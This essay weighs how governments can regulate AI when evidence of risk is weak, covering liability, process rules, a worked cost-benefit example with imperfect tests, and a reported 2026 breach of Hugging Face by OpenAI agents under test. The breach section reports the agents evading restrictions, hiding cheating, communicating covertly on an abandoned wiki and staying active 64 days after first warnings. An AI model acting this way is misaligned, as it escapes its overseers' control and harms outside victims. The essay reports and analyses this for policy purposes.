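Courts decide liability after harm has happened, so nobody has to forecast it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also quote a United Nations panel's doubts about how to prove causation, what counts as reasonable care, and how liability would handle losses "too large for a single firm to cover". The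 last problem is the worst for catastrophic risks. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it about a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would need to estimate the risk to set a price, and they would probably want tests to do so.

The precautionary principle is the most far-reaching argument for regulating when the tests are not trusted. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution rules out every option, because restrictions can do serious harm too. For example, a pause in AI development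 might delay a vaccine as well as a weapon. The Rio version avoids this objection, but to know whether a measure is cost-effective, a government still has to judge how likely the damage is.

### The case against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI makes that evidence harder to get. It responds to politicians and researchers who wanted "evidence-based" AI policy. Gavin Newsom, for example, wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

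They first argue that AI companies produce much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A long safe record can mislead them too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

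Casper and colleagues then show that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action" against tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped run the company's campaign of denial. After leaving, he wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

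These cases are less like AI than they seem. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the danger was real. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and those who had asked for more evidence proved right when scientists later concluded that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to people.

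Casper and colleagues' main proposal doesn't depend on the historical cases. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because such a rule costs little and produces the missing evidence.

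They list 15 process goals, including registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with meeting nine in full and the United States with one, a government AI institute. SB 53 has since added several in California. They also defend using thresholds of computing power and cost for this purpose. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to register it and do some extra paperwork.

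Unless they are required to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a fault may turn up in court, and Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 case that Ford lost partly because of such records. If every developer had to keep records, staying ignorant would no longer be an advantage. Casper and colleagues also want courts to be able to compare a company's records with its competitors', which would help with one of the problems of liability, deciding what counts as reasonable care.

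### The case for evidence first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to base restrictions on it. People can derive a probability from past frequencies, as car insurers do, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. For an AI catastrophe, they write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. There is no tested theory either, which leaves only the opinions of experts, who disagree enormously.

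The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that restricting powerful AI models can increase the danger. If a government lets only a few companies have them, a failure at one company affects everyone, and fewer people can use the models for defence. Restrictions also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can stop much misuse, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A real email from a bank and a fraudulent one may contain the same words. Email filters and banks have more of the context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences there. They call their approach resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Repairing old software, for instance, helps against both human and AI attackers, so a government can support it without settling any argument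 about superintelligence.

Resilience works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Companies can patch software within days, but a new virus could spread for months before anyone had a vaccine. Defenders also need to know which threats to prepare for. Project Glasswing aimed at resilience by giving companies time to repair their software, but it relied on tests that showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do and on a temporary restriction that kept the model from attackers.

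Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, made a related case in a 2024 essay calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They want policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or existing software. They also think the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before a government adopts a policy that is hard to reverse. This is reasonable, because a costly rule based on a mistake harms people and can discredit better-founded rules later.

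Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the essay didn't list, including one who was a vice president at Meta. Readers should have been told, but these ties don't make the argument wrong. Their better objection is that the essay's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague to show when governments had enough evidence to act.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors come closer to Casper and colleagues' view than the earlier essay did. They argue that policy should also help to generate evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring transparency and protecting outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Both sides therefore accept most process rules and disagree mainly about costly restrictions.

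### How much a poor test can justify

The strength of evidence a rule needs depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm and cost 10 units. Without a test, the safeguards would prevent 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 8 units of harm on average, which is less than they cost, so they aren't worth requiring.

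Suppose we add a poor test, which catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them along with 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless models. Only 80 of the 2,060 flagged models, or about 4%, are dangerous. But safeguards on a flagged model now save about 31 units on average, three times what they cost. A legislature could reasonably require them even though 96% of flagged models are harmless.

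The same result wouldn't justify a duty that prevents the same share of harm but imposes a burden of 100 units, such as a long delay. That duty is justified only if the chance of danger is above 12.5%. For a flag to raise the chance from 1% to that level, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models could flag no more than about 6% of harmless ones. The duty with a burden of 10 units is justified if the chance exceeds 1.25%, so the test could flag up to 64% of harmless models.

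This leniency has a limit, because developers may train their models to pass the test. If they did so until the test caught only 25% of dangerous models, a positive result would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to just under 1.25%, and even the cheap duty would no longer be worthwhile. Keeping the questions secret and using outside testers therefore matter more than making the test perfectly accurate.

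Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the 1%. The table repeats the calculation for three starting estimates, using the original test.

| Chance of danger before the test | Average saving without a test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | 139 | 10.4 |

Someone who starts at 0.1% would reject the cheap duty even after a positive result. Someone who starts at 5% would want the cheap duty even after a negative result, since 10.4 is slightly more than 10, and would accept the expensive duty after a positive one. These two people could agree completely about the quality of the test and still disagree about the law. A better test would narrow the gap, but much of the apparent dispute over benchmarks is about how dangerous AI was likely to be before any testing.

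### Do evaluations get in the way of regulation?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI oppose today's testing regime because they want stricter regulation. They argue that tests matter only if a bad result has legal consequences, and that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. In their view, people who might have pushed for strong laws spend their time testing models for the companies instead. They add that evaluators depend on the companies for access, and that when evaluators don't mention extinction, politicians conclude that nothing is urgent.

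The campaigners' most serious complaint is about the burden of proof. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners think companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue. A testing regime instead lets companies continue until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous.

Defenders of evaluators answer that laws do exist, in Europe, California, New York and elsewhere, and that the evaluators' work helped bring them about. Legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody has invented. Once competent testers exist, a law only has to require cooperation with them. American drug regulation also grew in steps: Congress set a safety requirement in 1938 but didn't require proof that drugs work until 1962.

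The defenders are right about the laws, although most of those laws still leave the decision about a bad result to the developer. Neither side has good evidence on whether testing has drawn effort away from lobbying. The campaigners have a point about the burden of proof, since the table shows that a poor test can't clear a model for someone who already thought the danger was substantial. But no test available today could prove that AI research is safe, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A ban would impose a much heavier burden than the duties in the example, and its supporters would need to show that the danger is large enough to justify it.

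### The breach of Hugging Face

Real incidents can persuade people who distrust tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations got around restrictions, communicated when they were supposed to be separate, and tried to hide their cheating. No human directed the individual steps.

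The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts whose findings are not subject to approval by governments or the UN. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in a real system. The panel finds that stopping the agents involved does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. It gives no probability of a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

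The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research rather than investigating the breach itself. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly all public knowledge of the breach comes from a handful of documents and one conference talk. METR has acknowledged that its investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach extended.

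Nguyen and colleagues use OpenAI's own disclosures to argue that the failure was managerial. An OpenAI team saw early warning signs on May 26. After another alert on June 27, staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. A more serious alert followed on July 5. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the work on July 7. The intrusion, which involved about 700 agents, began on July 10. OpenAI found the last version of the model still running on July 29, 64 days after the first signs.

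Tucker and colleagues also blame OpenAI, and think that describing such failures as startling machine behaviour "serves to hype the models". Critics can therefore call an incident marketing, just as they can a test. But this incident is hard to dismiss as a stunt, because it had a victim outside OpenAI, and the victim announced the breach five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The argument over whether to blame the model or its managers also matters less for regulation than it seems. Developers should have to stop a test when an alarm sounds, whether the agents had developed goals of their own or the managers were careless. A legislature could adopt that duty without deciding what goals, if any, the agents had.

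The breach is weaker evidence about catastrophe. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder reached several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company found no evidence of changes to its public models. One expert told the magazine that people would come to see the incident as a turning point, because tests of AI can now do real damage. But a single breach doesn't show how often such incidents happen, since nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without one.

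It can still change a starting estimate. If the person in the table who sees a 0.1% chance of danger believes that a breach like this is ten times as likely if such models are dangerous as if they aren't, it should raise her estimate to about 1%. A positive result on the poor test would then justify the cheap duty, which it didn't before.

### How politicians and regulators responded

Politicians of both parties demanded answers from OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation on September 10. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports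 that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would write the campaigners' approach to the burden of proof into law. By early November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were also making inquiries. Officials agreed that something had gone wrong but not on a law to address it, and a Republican objection blocked Mark Warner's bill less than three weeks after Hawley's letter.

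The breach also exposed gaps in reporting rules. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that state laws required OpenAI to report it. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of these kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute every part of this definition. Arnold and Llerena note that officials would often need a report to find out whether these conditions are met.

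They would require reports of surprising or dangerous behaviour even when nobody gets hurt, and would cover models that companies use only internally. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and explain the details later. This would be a low-burden process rule of the kind that both Casper and Bommasani support.

European law was somewhat better prepared. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the duty to report applies once a company puts a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

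The wiki in that headline was a separate incident. For two months, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on an abandoned German website, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered this. A duty to report can't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

Liability has had a slow start too. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court order to prevent more hacking, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, chose not to sue. Its chief executive instead asked for $100 million in computing power and the complete records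 of what the agents did (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A victim in the same industry may prefer a deal to a lawsuit, and a private deal sets no standard of care for other companies.

### The cost of waiting for incidents

A government that regulates only after an incident gets its evidence only after people have been harmed. In the worked example, releasing a flagged model without safeguards leaves society about 21 units worse off on average, because safeguards would prevent 31 units of harm and cost 10. Most flagged models are harmless, however, and there is about a 67% chance that ten in a row will be. People who opposed the safeguards would then seem to have been right.

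A clean record takes a long time to become reassuring. If *n* similar models have caused no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A government would need about 240 models without a disaster to show that the chance of danger is below 1.25%, where the cheap duty stops being worthwhile. Developers would replace the models with more capable ones long before then, and the old record would be weak evidence about the new models.

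Reporting near misses lets an industry learn about dangers with less harm. Pilots and airlines report dangerous events that end safely, and a NASA programme has collected such reports in confidence since 1976 so that others can learn from them. AI has only the beginnings of a similar system. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025, before the American state laws.

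The Hugging Face breach was a near miss in this sense, because it revealed a serious weakness with limited damage. Cyberattacks vary in severity, so governments can expect more warnings like it. They may get no such warning about biological weapons. A failed attempt could go unnoticed, and a successful one could kill thousands of people before investigators learned whether an AI model had helped. A government that won't act on disputed tests has to judge this danger by cruder signs, such as a model's size, or accept the risk that an outbreak will be its first clear evidence.
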